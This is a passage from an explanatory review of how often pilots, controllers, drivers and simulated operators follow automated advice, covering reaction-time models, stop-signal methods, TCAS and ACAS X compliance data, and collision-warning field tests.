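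*Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls* excluded alerts that nurses took more than 5 minutes to switch off. The researchers had observed that in these cases someone helped the patient before disabling the alarm. The time taken to switch off the alarm therefore didn't measure how long the patient waited for help, and an analyst should not count these alerts as ignored.

### How delays are distributed

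Reaction times have a minimum but no firm maximum, so their distribution usually has a long tail of slow responses. In a *lognormal* distribution, the logarithm of the reaction time follows a bell curve. An *ex-Gaussian* reaction time is the sum of two parts, one that follows a bell curve and one that is usually short but occasionally long. The second part produces most of the tail. If the first part averages 1.2 seconds and the second 0.8, the average reaction time is 2 seconds.

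*Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) used a lognormal distribution to simulate how long remote pilots take to respond to advice about nearby aircraft. The delay includes both the pilot's reaction and the communication link, and has a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds. Half of the simulated responses come within 3.4 seconds, a quarter take longer than 5, and 1.4% take longer than 12. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put about 5% of responses before the advice. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of real pilots.

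Borrowing a distribution of reaction times from another study is risky because delays vary widely with the task. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of how quickly drivers take back control from automated cars, found average times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment without urgency in which individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Published delays can still help rule out an implausible fit. If operators in very similar tasks almost always respond within 10 seconds, the analyst can reject the account in which some drone operators take 96 seconds.

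Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, explained the long tail with a *drift–diffusion model*. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to act on, which can take a long time when the evidence is weak. The model adds a separate period for perceiving the signal and moving. Sheng and colleagues fitted it to simulator data from 64 drivers, who each received eight requests to take over. A model like this could help a designer find out whether people are slow to decide or slow to move, but only the total delay is recorded, so the split between the two depends on the model's assumptions.

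### Differences between people

Delays vary more in a log that combines fast and slow people than they do for any one person. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms*, allowed for this in a simulator study of 30 drivers. Each driver received requests to take over with the pedals, a button or the steering wheel. The researchers plotted the share of drivers who had not yet taken over at each moment. In their model for routine situations, they gave each driver a multiplier, called a *frailty*, for the tendency to respond at any moment. Drivers differed by a statistically significant amount both when leaving and when joining a motorway.

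Their model has no p, because it assumes that everyone eventually responds. That was reasonable here, since every driver did respond, the slowest after 6.64 seconds. The model also has no background term, which is harder to defend. Karimi and colleagues told drivers to wait for the request, but had to drop five cases in which drivers took over before it. The shortest delay they kept was 0.04 seconds, which is far too short to be a reaction to the request. Some drivers evidently took over for reasons other than the request, which may also explain a few of the delays just after it.

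When each person receives only a few suggestions, a *hierarchical model* can estimate individual rates by combining each person's record with the group's. Suppose an operator follows 4 of 10 suggestions, and the group follows 63% on average. The weight given to the group average depends on how much people differ. If it equals the weight of ten suggestions, the estimate for this operator is (4 + 6.3) / 20, or about 52%. If the operator had followed 40 of 100 suggestions, the estimate would be about 42%, because the operator's own data would count for much more. The model can estimate typical delays in the same way.

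Pooling also pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the average. This reduces the error from chance, but it can hide an operator who really ignores most advice. Pooling works best when the group is fairly similar, so an analyst who pools trainees with experts should probably let the two groups have different averages.

### Timing a decision not to act

Someone who follows a suggestion such as "hold position" makes no response that can be timed. Psychologists solved a similar problem with the *stop-signal task*. Participants press a button when they see a go signal, such as an arrow, but on a minority of trials a second signal tells them not to press. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* explains Logan and Cowan's 1984 model of this task as a race between two runners, one started by the go signal and the other by the stop signal. If the stop runner finishes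 first, the participant doesn't press the button.

Researchers can't observe when the stopping process finishes, but they can infer it from how often people fail to stop. In an example from *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control*, the stop signal comes 100 milliseconds after the go signal on average, and participants fail to stop half the time. The stopping process must therefore finish when half of ordinary presses would already have happened. On trials without a stop signal, half of the presses come within 300 milliseconds, so stopping must finish about 300 milliseconds after the go signal, or 200 after the stop signal.

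The ordinary presses serve as a background because they show what people would have done, and when, without the second signal. In the drone example, suppose the assistant issues "shift left" and soon replaces it with "hold position". The analyst could compare how often operators still move left with how long they usually take to respond to "shift left" alone. This works only if the action to be cancelled has a known starting point. The method cannot time a pilot's response to a TCAS instruction to keep the present vertical speed, because there may be no planned change to cancel.

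Separating slow responses from missing ones is also a problem for the race model. Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, extended the model to include *trigger failures*, trials on which the stop runner never starts. Suppose that half of the stop trials end in a press, but that on a fifth of all stop trials the participant never began to stop. The other failures are 30% of all stop trials, or 37.5% of those on which stopping began. If ordinary presses follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 60, then 37.5% of them come within about 281 milliseconds. The estimated stopping time falls from 200 to 181 milliseconds, so ignoring trigger failures makes people look slower to stop than they are.

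*Failures of cognitive control or attention* applied this method to patients with schizophrenia to test whether they were slow to stop or sometimes failed to register the signal. The distinction matters for advice too, because sending a message sooner helps only people who notice it. In *Reliability of triggering the stop process*, the estimated share of trigger failures ranged from 2.5% to 45% across participants, so a single value of p may not describe any of them.

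*Failing to attend versus failing to stop* compared such estimates with a direct measure based on participants' movements. The movement data showed trigger failures on about 1% of stop trials, nearly all from a few people, while the hierarchical model estimated a rate near zero. The two measures did not identify the same failures. The researchers attributed this to the small number of failures and to pooling data across participants, which they did because each person had too few trials.

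The usual race model also assumes the two runners don't affect each other. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* develops versions that drop this assumption. The formula for M(t) needs similar caution about this assumption.

### When there are too few cases for a curve

A short log rarely contains enough late responses to show where the curve levels off. In that case, it is better not to fit a model but to report the raw rate at several thresholds, with a lowest and highest value at each to account for unclear cases. In the earlier invented log of ten suggestions, the unclear cases are the move at 0.1 seconds and the move already under way.

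| Threshold | Clearly timed matches | Unclear cases | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 s | 4 | 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 s | 6 | 2 | 60% | 80% |

The lowest rate counts both unclear cases as not followed, and the highest counts both as followed. Neither bound depends on an assumption about why a suggestion ended. A suggestion that the assistant withdrew after 1.5 seconds without a response would be clear at the 1-second threshold but unclear at the other two.

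They don't account for chance, which matters more in a log this small. If the operator followed exactly 6 of 10 suggestions, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 31% to 83%. They also don't account for the background. If the analyst has measured B at each threshold, the table should show it. Otherwise, the highest raw rate is only an upper limit on the corrected rate in this log, because any background would lower the corrected rate under the formula above. If the analyst also publishes the individual delays, others can recalculate the rate once a better estimate of B or a longer log is available.

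## Can someone who obeys every suggestion still score low?

*Timing the Message*, the 2025 paper on spoken suggestions, used simulated people who never refuse an instruction, yet in one task they acted on only 4% of the messages. Researchers set how fast simulated operators react and whether they mean to obey, but an analyst rarely knows either about real operators, so a low following rate among real operators has several possible explanations.

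Hsu and colleagues trained their assistants by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error form of machine learning. In a lunar-landing game, the pilot has to reach a platform without entering danger zones that only the assistant can see. In a highway task, the driver passes three merging points and wrongly expects the other cars to give way. In a kitchen task, the cook sees only a few squares ahead and doesn't know which workstations are occupied.

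Each simulated person has a way of doing the task alone, which a message overrides for a while:

action = f(c) if d ≤ Δt ≤ d + h, and π(s) otherwise

Here f(c) is the action that message c calls for, and Δt is the time since the person understood it. The reaction delay is d, and h is how long the person keeps up the action. π(s) is what the person would do unaided in situation s. Each time step is the length of one spoken word, about 0.3 seconds, and d is normally two steps.

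Hsu and colleagues define the *follow-through rate* as the share of delivered messages that the person understands and acts on. The formula has no latency threshold and no term for refusal, so a message can go unfollowed only if something interrupts it before the person begins to respond.

### Following and succeeding

The table compares three trained assistants, which differ in the delays they allowed for during training. Success means completing the task safely.

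| Delays the assistant allows for | Piloting: success | Piloting: follow-through | Driving: success | Driving: follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 83% | 28% | 4% |
| Speaking time | 94% | 82% | 87% | 32% |
| Speaking and reaction time | 97% | 82% | 93% | 18% |

In piloting, the follow-through rate is almost the same for an assistant that usually fails and one that nearly always succeeds. A fourth assistant, which used fixed rules, had a 76% follow-through rate, but the pilots it advised never landed safely. The simulated pilots mostly followed the advice, but it came too late or was wrong.

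In driving, the best assistant succeeded 93% of the time, although drivers acted on only 18% of its messages. Following a few messages may be enough, because there are only three merges and a driver who obeys a five-word message continues the action for eight steps. The difference between 18% and 32% may not be meaningful, since the rates varied widely between training runs.

The kitchen task was a demonstration and did not measure how often people follow advice. When the assistant said "Go down, all stations occupied", the cook began to move after the first two words and changed plans after the fifth.

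### One step too slow

Hsu and colleagues also varied the pilot's reaction delay. They trained one assistant on delays drawn from a bell curve with a mean of two steps and a standard deviation of half a step. For comparison, they trained a separate assistant for each exact delay.

| Pilot's delay | Trained on about 2 steps: follow-through | Success | Trained on this exact delay: follow-through | Success |
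|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 68% | 97% | 82% | 94% |
| 1 step | 68% | 98% | 71% | 98% |
| 2 steps | 81% | 96% | 82% | 97% |
| 3 steps | 4% | 0% | 88% | 11% |
| 4 steps | 1% | 0% | 28% | 10% |

When the delay rises from two steps to three, the first assistant's follow-through rate falls from 81% to 4%, although the pilot is just as obedient and only 0.3 seconds slower. Training on a wider distribution of delays raises the rate only to 5%, even though about one in six delays drawn from that distribution is three steps or more.

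The most likely reason is that the assistant replaced its messages before the pilot could respond. Suppose it takes 0.6 seconds to say "shift left" and issues a new instruction 1.4 seconds after it began speaking. A pilot with a delay of two steps starts to move at 1.2 seconds and counts as following, but a pilot with a delay of three steps would start at 1.5 seconds, after the instruction has changed. If this happens every time, the first pilot scores 100% and the second scores zero.

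The assistant also spoke twice as often to the slower pilot, which would have made the problem worse. Hsu and colleagues don't count the messages lost this way, but they report that changes in traffic often interrupted longer driving messages and lowered follow-through. Replacement doesn't explain every low score. In the driving example they illustrate, the assistant that ignored all delays overwrote almost none of its messages, yet its follow-through rate across all drives was the 4% given in the first table. Crashes may have ended some of those drives before the driver could respond.

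The assistant trained for a delay of exactly three steps had the highest follow-through rate in the table, at 88%, but succeeded only 11% of the time. It apparently learned to give the pilot time to respond, but the responses still came too late to avoid the danger zones.

A reaction time of three steps is not slow for a person. Green's figure for a driver reacting to the brake lights ahead is about four steps. Even though hands are faster than feet, many real pilots would probably be too slow for this assistant.

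### Using simulated people to check a score

To interpret a following rate in a particular task, an analyst can run the assistant with two simulated operators, one who obeys every suggestion and one who ignores them all, and apply the same scoring rule to both logs. Suppose the obedient operator scores 20%, the one who ignores the assistant scores 5%, and real operators score 17%. The real operators are then 80% of the way from ignoring everything to obeying everything, although 17% on its own looks like widespread refusal.

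The comparison depends on the assumed reaction delay. With the first assistant in the table, the obedient pilot's score could be 81% or 4% if that delay differs by just 0.3 seconds, so the analyst should try a range of plausible delays. If the score changes this much within the range, the analyst cannot tell from the log how willing people were to follow advice. The same is true with the survival methods described earlier if the assistant replaces every message before a response could begin, because every case is then censored and the right estimate is "unknown" rather than zero.

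Hsu and colleagues ran their experiments without human participants, and their assistant apparently remains untested with people. The most similar later study is *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which people learned to steer a racing drone in a simulator while an AI coach gave spoken feedback. The coach waited at least 5 seconds between cues so that learners weren't overloaded and had time to act on each one. Five seconds is almost 17 of the steps Hsu and colleagues used, so most responses could begin before the next cue. But the study tested learning, with unassisted laps before and after the coaching. Also, a driver approaching a merge may not have 5 seconds between messages.

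### When the system cannot know how fast the pilot will be

Designers of aircraft collision avoidance have worked on this problem for much longer. TCAS plans its advice around the standard pilot described earlier, who starts to respond to a first advisory after 5 seconds. It predicts where a standard climb and a standard descent by this pilot would take the aircraft, picks the direction that gives more separation, and then chooses the gentlest vertical speed that provides enough separation (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

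Additional rules allow for pilots who behave differently, but they cannot cover every case. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting this and instructing the second crew to climb instead. Engineers later added a rule for that situation.

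*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) replaced the standard pilot with one whose delay is random. After a first advisory, a pilot who has not yet responded has a 1/6 chance of starting to respond each second. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but a third of pilots take longer than that, and 13% take longer than 10 seconds. When the advisory changes, the chance is 1/4 each second, for an average delay of 3 seconds.

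A computer then worked out the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each situation. The penalty is 1 for a near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, 0.01 for a first advisory or a reversal, and 0.009 for a demand for a faster climb or descent. The researchers used half a million simulated encounters to compare the result with TCAS and with a version optimised for pilots who always respond to a first advisory after exactly 5 seconds. The table gives near collisions per 100,000 encounters.

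| System | Pilots take exactly 5 s | Pilots take 5 s on average |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 |
| Optimised for exactly 5 s | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Optimised for random delays | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Random delays more than doubled the near collisions for both systems that assume a fixed delay, although the average delay was the same. Allowing for random delays during design removed most of that increase, with almost no loss of performance when pilots responded on time. It raised the share of encounters with alerts from 11.5% to 12.9%, still far below the 47.5% for TCAS.

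The last system had an advantage in this comparison because the random pilots came from the same model used to design it. A version designed for a different random model did nearly as well with these pilots, at 7.9, which suggests that allowing for some variation matters more than the exact model.

### What the system does differently

In a simplified example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, a system that assumes pilots respond after exactly 5 seconds issues no alert in the last 5 seconds before a collision, because the response would come too late. If the system is instead optimised on the assumption that some pilots might respond at once, it does issue a late alert, because the alert could still save the aircraft.

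Assumptions about the pilot also affect whether changing the advice is worth the risk. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two models of a pilot who is already descending as instructed when the advice changes. In the first, the pilot drops the old instruction immediately and has only a 1/4 chance each second of starting on the new one. An instruction to descend faster could therefore interrupt a useful descent, and the system never gives one in the situation they plotted. In the second, the pilot keeps following the old instruction until switching to the new one. A stronger instruction then doesn't interrupt the descent, and the system sometimes gives one. The system also reverses its advice in more situations under this model, because a pilot who is still descending needs more time to start climbing.

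The system cannot directly observe whether the pilot is responding, so every second it updates the probability of a response from the aircraft's vertical speed. Before the first measurement after an advisory, the probability that the pilot has started to respond is 1/6. If the measured change in speed is ten times as likely from a pilot who is responding as from one who is not, the probability rises by Bayes' rule to 10 / (10 + 5), or 67%. In one simulated encounter, the probability reached 95% ten seconds after the pilot began to respond.

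This could also be a better way to read a log than a response window, because it gives each suggestion a probability of having been followed instead of a yes or no. But it does not solve the problem of background matches. The model treats the movements of a pilot who is not responding as random, so a crew that had already decided to descend would appear to be obeying.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, acknowledge that these models leave out pilots who move against the advice or respond with varying strength. The models describe late responses well, but they cannot represent a pilot who never responds, because every pilot in them eventually obeys if the advisory lasts long enough.

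This work led to ACAS X, a planned successor to TCAS whose logic allows for a wide variety of delays. Kochenderfer and colleagues report simulations in which an early version cut the risk of a near collision by nearly half and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. Those gains come from the whole redesign, so they don't show how much the pilot model contributed. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) added ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, to international standards. European rules have allowed it as an alternative to the current TCAS since March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*.

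Automation can also carry out the response, as it does on some Airbus aircraft. A study for the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, found that automatic responses made a significant difference if they began within 4 seconds.

### Why an average following rate can mislead a designer

In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) modelled whether pilots respond, rather than how late they respond. In each of nearly four million simulated encounters, a pilot either responded to every advisory with the standard delay or responded to none. Londner and Moss assumed that pilots always responded unless the encounter began with a climb or descend advisory. For encounters that did, one version set the chance of responding at 66% every time. Another varied the chance by encounter, with an average of 66%, using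 patterns from American radar recordings.

The estimated collision risk was higher in the second version, although the average response rate was the same, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most. Londner and Moss point out that relying on a single average could also lead a system to choose the wrong advice. A descent may look safer if every pilot is assumed to be equally likely to obey, but if pilots in that situation are more likely to obey an instruction to climb, telling them to climb could prevent more collisions.

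## How often do pilots and air traffic controllers follow urgent advice?

The American recordings that Londner and Moss used come from a monitoring programme that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began in 2008. Radars near large airports pick up a message from the aircraft whenever a TCAS resolution advisory is active, and analysts match it to the aircraft's track. In *TCAS Operational Performance Assessment in the U.S. National Airspace* (2010), Olson and Olszta examined more than 15,000 advisories from five busy areas between April and September 2009. They found no significant fault in the logic of TCAS, but pilots complied with climb and descend advisories less often than its design assumes. Londner and Moss give the compliance rates as 41% for climb advisories and 59% for descend.

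*Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display* (Cleveland, 2013) says that, for these rates, aircraft had to climb or descend at more than 400 feet per minute to count as following an advisory, although the advisories called for 1,500. Cleveland calls this definition generous and puts the combined rate at 50–60%. That looks slightly high, since 41% and 59% would average about 48% if climb advisories were as common as in later American data.

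Londner and Moss applied the same threshold to 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016 and gave pilots 15 seconds to reach it. A standard pilot in level flight passes 400 feet per minute in under 6 seconds. Even an aircraft moving the wrong way at 2,000 feet per minute needs about 10 seconds, so this rule doesn't count standard responses as failures, as the European Method A does at 8 seconds. The overall following rate was 56%.

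| First advisory | Share of encounters | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 63.5% | 44% |
| Descend | 36.5% | 77% |
| Climb, excluding parallel approaches | 46.2% | 58% |
| Descend, excluding parallel approaches | 21.8% | 69% |
| Opposite to the aircraft's vertical motion | 35.2% | 29% |
| Opposite to its motion, on a parallel approach | 15.7% | 7% |

The lowest rate is for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. Nearly all the advisories in the last row were climb advisories issued to descending crews. IATA advises crews who receive a climb advisory in landing configuration to abandon the landing and go around. Londner and Moss consider the low rate reasonable because the pilots could often see the other aircraft and TCAS tends to alert unnecessarily in this situation.

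Parallel approaches also inflate the rate for descend advisories. An aircraft coming in to land is already descending, often at more than 400 feet per minute, so it can meet the rule even if the pilot ignores the advisory. The table implies that pilots followed about 89% of descend advisories on parallel approaches, but the background match rate there must be very high. Without parallel approaches, the gap between climb and descend advisories shrinks from 33 percentage points to 11.

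American crews may also decline an advisory when they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep safely clear of it, so some of the responses counted as non-compliance were within the rules.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) summarised a series of experiments in a simulator that combined a flight deck with air traffic control. Airline pilots flew in a busy stream of arrivals to Dallas-Fort Worth under a controller's direction, with a full version of TCAS on board. The researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgement to resolve traffic events, which gave them more freedom than an order to obey every advisory.

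On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but Pritchett and Fleming report that they complied fully in only 68% of runs. If full compliance means 100% of the duration, pilots in the other runs complied for about 89% of it on average. In a 30-second advisory, they would have been out of compliance for about 3 seconds. The measure presumably allows for reaction time, because the standard pilot's 8.1 seconds would take up more than a quarter of a 30-second advisory.

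The 68% therefore comes from a strict test of whether pilots kept complying, while the American radar rule requires only that they reach a modest speed once. A pilot who climbs as instructed but levels off too soon counts as complying under the radar rule but not under the simulator rule.

The experiments also tested ways to raise compliance, such as helping pilots see why TCAS issued an instruction to manoeuvre. Cleveland explains that the cockpit traffic display emphasises how close other aircraft are, whereas TCAS also uses the time until they meet, and its thresholds change with altitude. The advice can therefore look arbitrary or plainly wrong to a pilot. In an incident report that Cleveland quotes, one pilot wrote, "Descending into an airplane that is clearly descending?"

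Changing the display had no significant effect in Pritchett and Fleming's experiments. *Characterizing Pilots' Interactions with the Aircraft Collision Avoidance System* (Coso, Fleming and Pritchett, 2011) found in incident reports from 2008 to 2010 that the availability and presentation of traffic information affected compliance. These findings do not necessarily conflict. The reports cover only incidents that pilots chose to describe, so they can show that poor information contributed to some refusals, but not that a better display would prevent many.

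*Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes a programme in which pilots practised with conflicting information from TCAS and air traffic control, rather than responding to each advisory in isolation. In a comparison of 18 trained airline pilots with 16 others, the trained pilots complied sooner, manoeuvred less aggressively and responded more consistently when the controller's guidance conflicted with the advisory. However, the percentage measure of compliance did not change significantly.

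### What pilots say they did

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports an online survey in which 3,800 pilots answered questions about the previous five years. Of the 1,321 who had received an advisory and answered the follow-up questions, 194 (15%) recalled at least one that they could not follow or did not follow precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from their answers that pilots had not followed 229 of at least 2,048 advisories, or about 11%.

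That implies a following rate of about 89%, far above the 38% and 55% from European radar. The likely explanation is that pilots remember ignoring an advisory but may never have noticed flying one too slowly or too weakly. In 2011 data cited by EUROCONTROL, crews failed to comply with 35% of advisories en route. They flew at the wrong vertical speed in 21%, did not react in 11%, and went the wrong way in 3%. The survey's 11% is much closer to the 14% in which crews did not react or went the wrong way than to the full 35%. It is also close to the 10% of pilots in the European radar study who did not respond or moved the wrong way under Method B.

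Written records can give an even lower figure. IATA searched databases for key words and found that crews had not followed about 4% of advisories worldwide and 1% in Europe. This kind of search finds only events that someone described using those key words.

Self-reports can understate or overstate how often pilots refuse advisories. Many of the refusals broke company rules, so pilots had a reason not to report them, and 55 of the 194 who admitted refusing an advisory did not say how many they had refused. Pilots may also forget advisories that required nothing of them, such as those to monitor vertical speed. These made up only 6% of the followed advisories in the survey, but *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) reports a share of 40–45% in monitoring data. Leaving out these easily followed advisories would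 make the refusal rate look too high.

The survey is more useful for comparing situations. Pilots reported that 13.5% of the advisories they followed occurred below 3,000 feet. For advisories they did not follow, the share was about 46%, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the results. If pilots failed to follow 11% of advisories overall, these shares imply that they failed to follow about 30% below 3,000 feet and 7% above it. These estimates are rough because each pilot described only one event in detail. Still, they support the belief that pilots disregard advisories more often at low altitude, which the European radar study could not confirm.

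In the survey, the type of advisory made no apparent difference to whether pilots followed it. Climb advisories made up 34% of both the followed and the unfollowed cases, whereas American and European radar data both show pilots following climb advisories at low rates. An earlier warning also made little difference. Of the pilots who followed the advisory, 80% had received a traffic advisory first, compared with 76% of those who did not follow it.

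### Why pilots decide against an advisory

The most common reason pilots gave in the survey for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. Another 15% of the pilots said that the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were too close to the ground. EUROCONTROL counts about 38% of the reasons as possibly legitimate, including false advisories, closely spaced runways and limits on the aircraft's performance. On that basis, pilots disregarded about 7% of all advisories without a valid reason.

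Under international rules, seeing the other aircraft is not a valid reason to disobey TCAS, and one of EUROCONTROL's cases shows why. A business jet was approaching an airport when a small Cessna turned towards it. The jet's crew could see the Cessna and kept descending when TCAS told them to climb, but they had not noticed that the Cessna was descending too. The aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. If the crew had obeyed, the aircraft would have passed more than 250 feet apart vertically.

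A controller's instruction can also conflict with the advisory. Over Switzerland in 2011, two aircraft were on conflicting tracks after a controller's error. The crew of a Hahn Air business jet received a TCAS advisory to climb but followed the controller's clearance to descend. They passed an airliner with a separation of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Both pilots were experienced managers at their company, and the investigators found no explanation for their choice.

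In other cases, the advice itself seems wrong. TCAS told the crew of a Boeing 777 to descend through the altitude of a business jet that was climbing from below. The captain feared that this would bring them closer and levelled off instead. TCAS then strengthened and finally reversed the instruction, but the jet was already behind them when the crew began to respond to the reversal. The two aircraft had passed 100 to 200 feet apart vertically.

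Pilots also have some reason to think an advisory is unnecessary. Olszta and Olson examined 36,689 advisories from five American terminal areas and linked about three quarters of them to normal, safe spacing. TCAS can alert when aircraft are 500 feet apart vertically, a standard separation between airliners and small aircraft flying by sight.

But most of these advisories required little or no action. Only 15% of them, or about 11% of all advisories, required a climb or descent. Climb and descend advisories made up about 35% of the total, so roughly three in ten climb or descend advisories arose from normal spacing. That is enough to make a pilot sceptical, but the pilot can't use it to identify which advisories are safe to ignore.

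Londner and Moss found that when pilots did not respond to an advisory, the aircraft often passed exactly 500 or 1,000 feet apart, which are standard spacings. Many of those encounters were probably routine. But pilots who respond move away from the standard spacing, so this pattern is not proof that pilots were especially good at recognising which advisories they could ignore.

### When the autopilot flies the advisory

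On some aircraft, including some Airbus models, the autopilot can fly the advisory, but the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot. EUROCONTROL looked for ways to reduce the danger after a pilot fails to follow an advisory correctly. The only measure it found for the crew was equipment that lets the autopilot fly the advisory or guides the pilot through it.

Most of the evidence on how pilots use automation that flies TCAS avoidance manoeuvres comes from simulators. In *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, Pritchett (2014) reports that airline pilots let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing and the controller had given a conflicting instruction. The automation therefore helped least when pilots were already most likely to disagree with TCAS. It also made it harder for some pilots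 to remember afterwards which autopilot settings they had been using and what speed or altitude the controller had assigned.

Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic execution increased full compliance but greatly reduced the percentage measure for crossing climbs, in which the aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude. A designer who looked only at overall compliance would miss that reduction.

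In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023), NASA researchers had 12 helicopter pilots fly an electric aircraft in a simulator, using a newer system that can also advise turns. Each pilot flew ten encounters with manual control and ten with automatic responses. When flying manually, pilots began to respond after 2.05 seconds on average. The researchers regard this as about the fastest response anyone could expect, because advisories came repeatedly and the pilots had little else to do.

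Automation made almost no difference to compliance. Pilots contradicted the advice 8 times in 120 manual encounters and 9 times in 120 automatic ones. The most common reason was that a descent had brought them too close to the ground, which this version of the system did not take into account. Smith and colleagues state that pilots complied with all advisories within 5 seconds, yet they also count these 17 cases as non-compliance. Both can be true because a pilot can begin the manoeuvre promptly and then stop while the advisory is still active.

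Automation seems to help more when manual control is slow. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern asked six licensed pilots to fly a simulated drone from a desk while responding to TCAS advisories and talking to air traffic control. The pilots responded by editing the drone's route, using a quicker altitude control, or accepting or rejecting a change the computer had prepared.

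| Control | Complied | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the route | 74% | 10.75 s |
| Quick altitude control | 64% | 12.20 s |
| Accepting or rejecting a prepared change | 90% | 3.45 s |

If a pilot did nothing for 5 seconds, the computer made the change, which Kenny and Fern suggest contributed to the 90% rate. The rates for the first two methods include many responses that took longer than the 5 seconds TCAS allows, so counting only responses within 5 seconds would have widened the gap.

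Some failures were mistakes rather than refusals, because pilots occasionally entered the wrong altitude. Pilots using the quick altitude control began 42% of their responses before the advisory came. They could see the traffic on a display and knew the control was slow.

### Controllers and advice in their own style

Air traffic controllers usually have more time than pilots, since they try to separate aircraft before TCAS has to intervene. Experimental software can detect a coming conflict and propose a solution, such as a turn for one of the aircraft, and the controller accepts or rejects it.

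Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested whether controllers prefer advice that resembles their own way of working. They call this match *strategic conformance*. In simulations, 16 professional controllers accepted matching advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports a similar preference among nine trainees. The trainees also used two displays of the same advice differently.

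These acceptance rates still need correcting for what controllers would have chosen anyway. Suppose a controller would choose the matching solution unaided in 80% of cases and accepts it in 90% when advised. The corrected following rate is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 50%. If the controller would choose a different solution unaided in 10% of cases but accepts it in 60% when advised, the corrected rate is about 56%, so this advice has slightly more influence despite its lower acceptance rate. A designer who wants controllers to accept good advice quickly may still prefer matching advice, but one who wants to improve their decisions needs to know how often they accept a better solution than their own.

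Controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they believed that a computer had produced them. They may have been prejudiced against automation, or there may be other reasons. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn used simulations with 14 controllers to examine three possible explanations: whether controllers solve the same problem consistently, whether they judge advice by its source, and how the display presents the advice. Consistency matters because it limits how much acceptance to expect. If a controller repeats the same solution only 75% of the time, rejecting it in a quarter of cases need not show any bias against the computer.

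More recent experiments have used machine learning to produce the matching advice. In simulations with more than 30 controllers in two countries, researchers first recorded how each controller solved conflicts and trained models on those decisions. The controllers then received advice based on their own style, the group's average, or an optimised solution. How well the advice matched their style affected whether they accepted it. Their response to the optimised solutions depended particularly on how much distance the advice left between the aircraft.

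## How often do drivers follow warnings and advice from the car?

Drivers have more freedom than pilots to ignore automated advice. No rule requires them to brake when a warning sounds, and many cars let them switch the warnings off. The time they have to respond ranges from a second or two for a collision warning to half a minute or so for a recommended speed for approaching the next traffic light.

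### Warnings of a collision ahead

Much of the evidence on collision warnings predates the spread of automatic braking. For *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016) collected about a year of data from 1,958 privately owned General Motors cars of model year 2013. Each car used a camera and fixed rules to alert the driver when it was closing too fast on another vehicle. After each alert, the car transmitted a few measurements, including how soon the driver braked.

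The researchers scored an alert only if the driver still had a foot on the accelerator when it came. They counted braking that began 0.4 to 3 seconds after the alert.

| Situation ahead | Share of all alerts | Drivers who braked |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slowing | 19% | 81% |
| Car ahead stopped | 0.4% | 76% |
| Car ahead slower but not braking, or accelerating | 31% | 46% |
| Oncoming car in another lane | 2% | 34% |
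| Car ahead no longer in the driver's path 4 seconds later | 47% | 19% |

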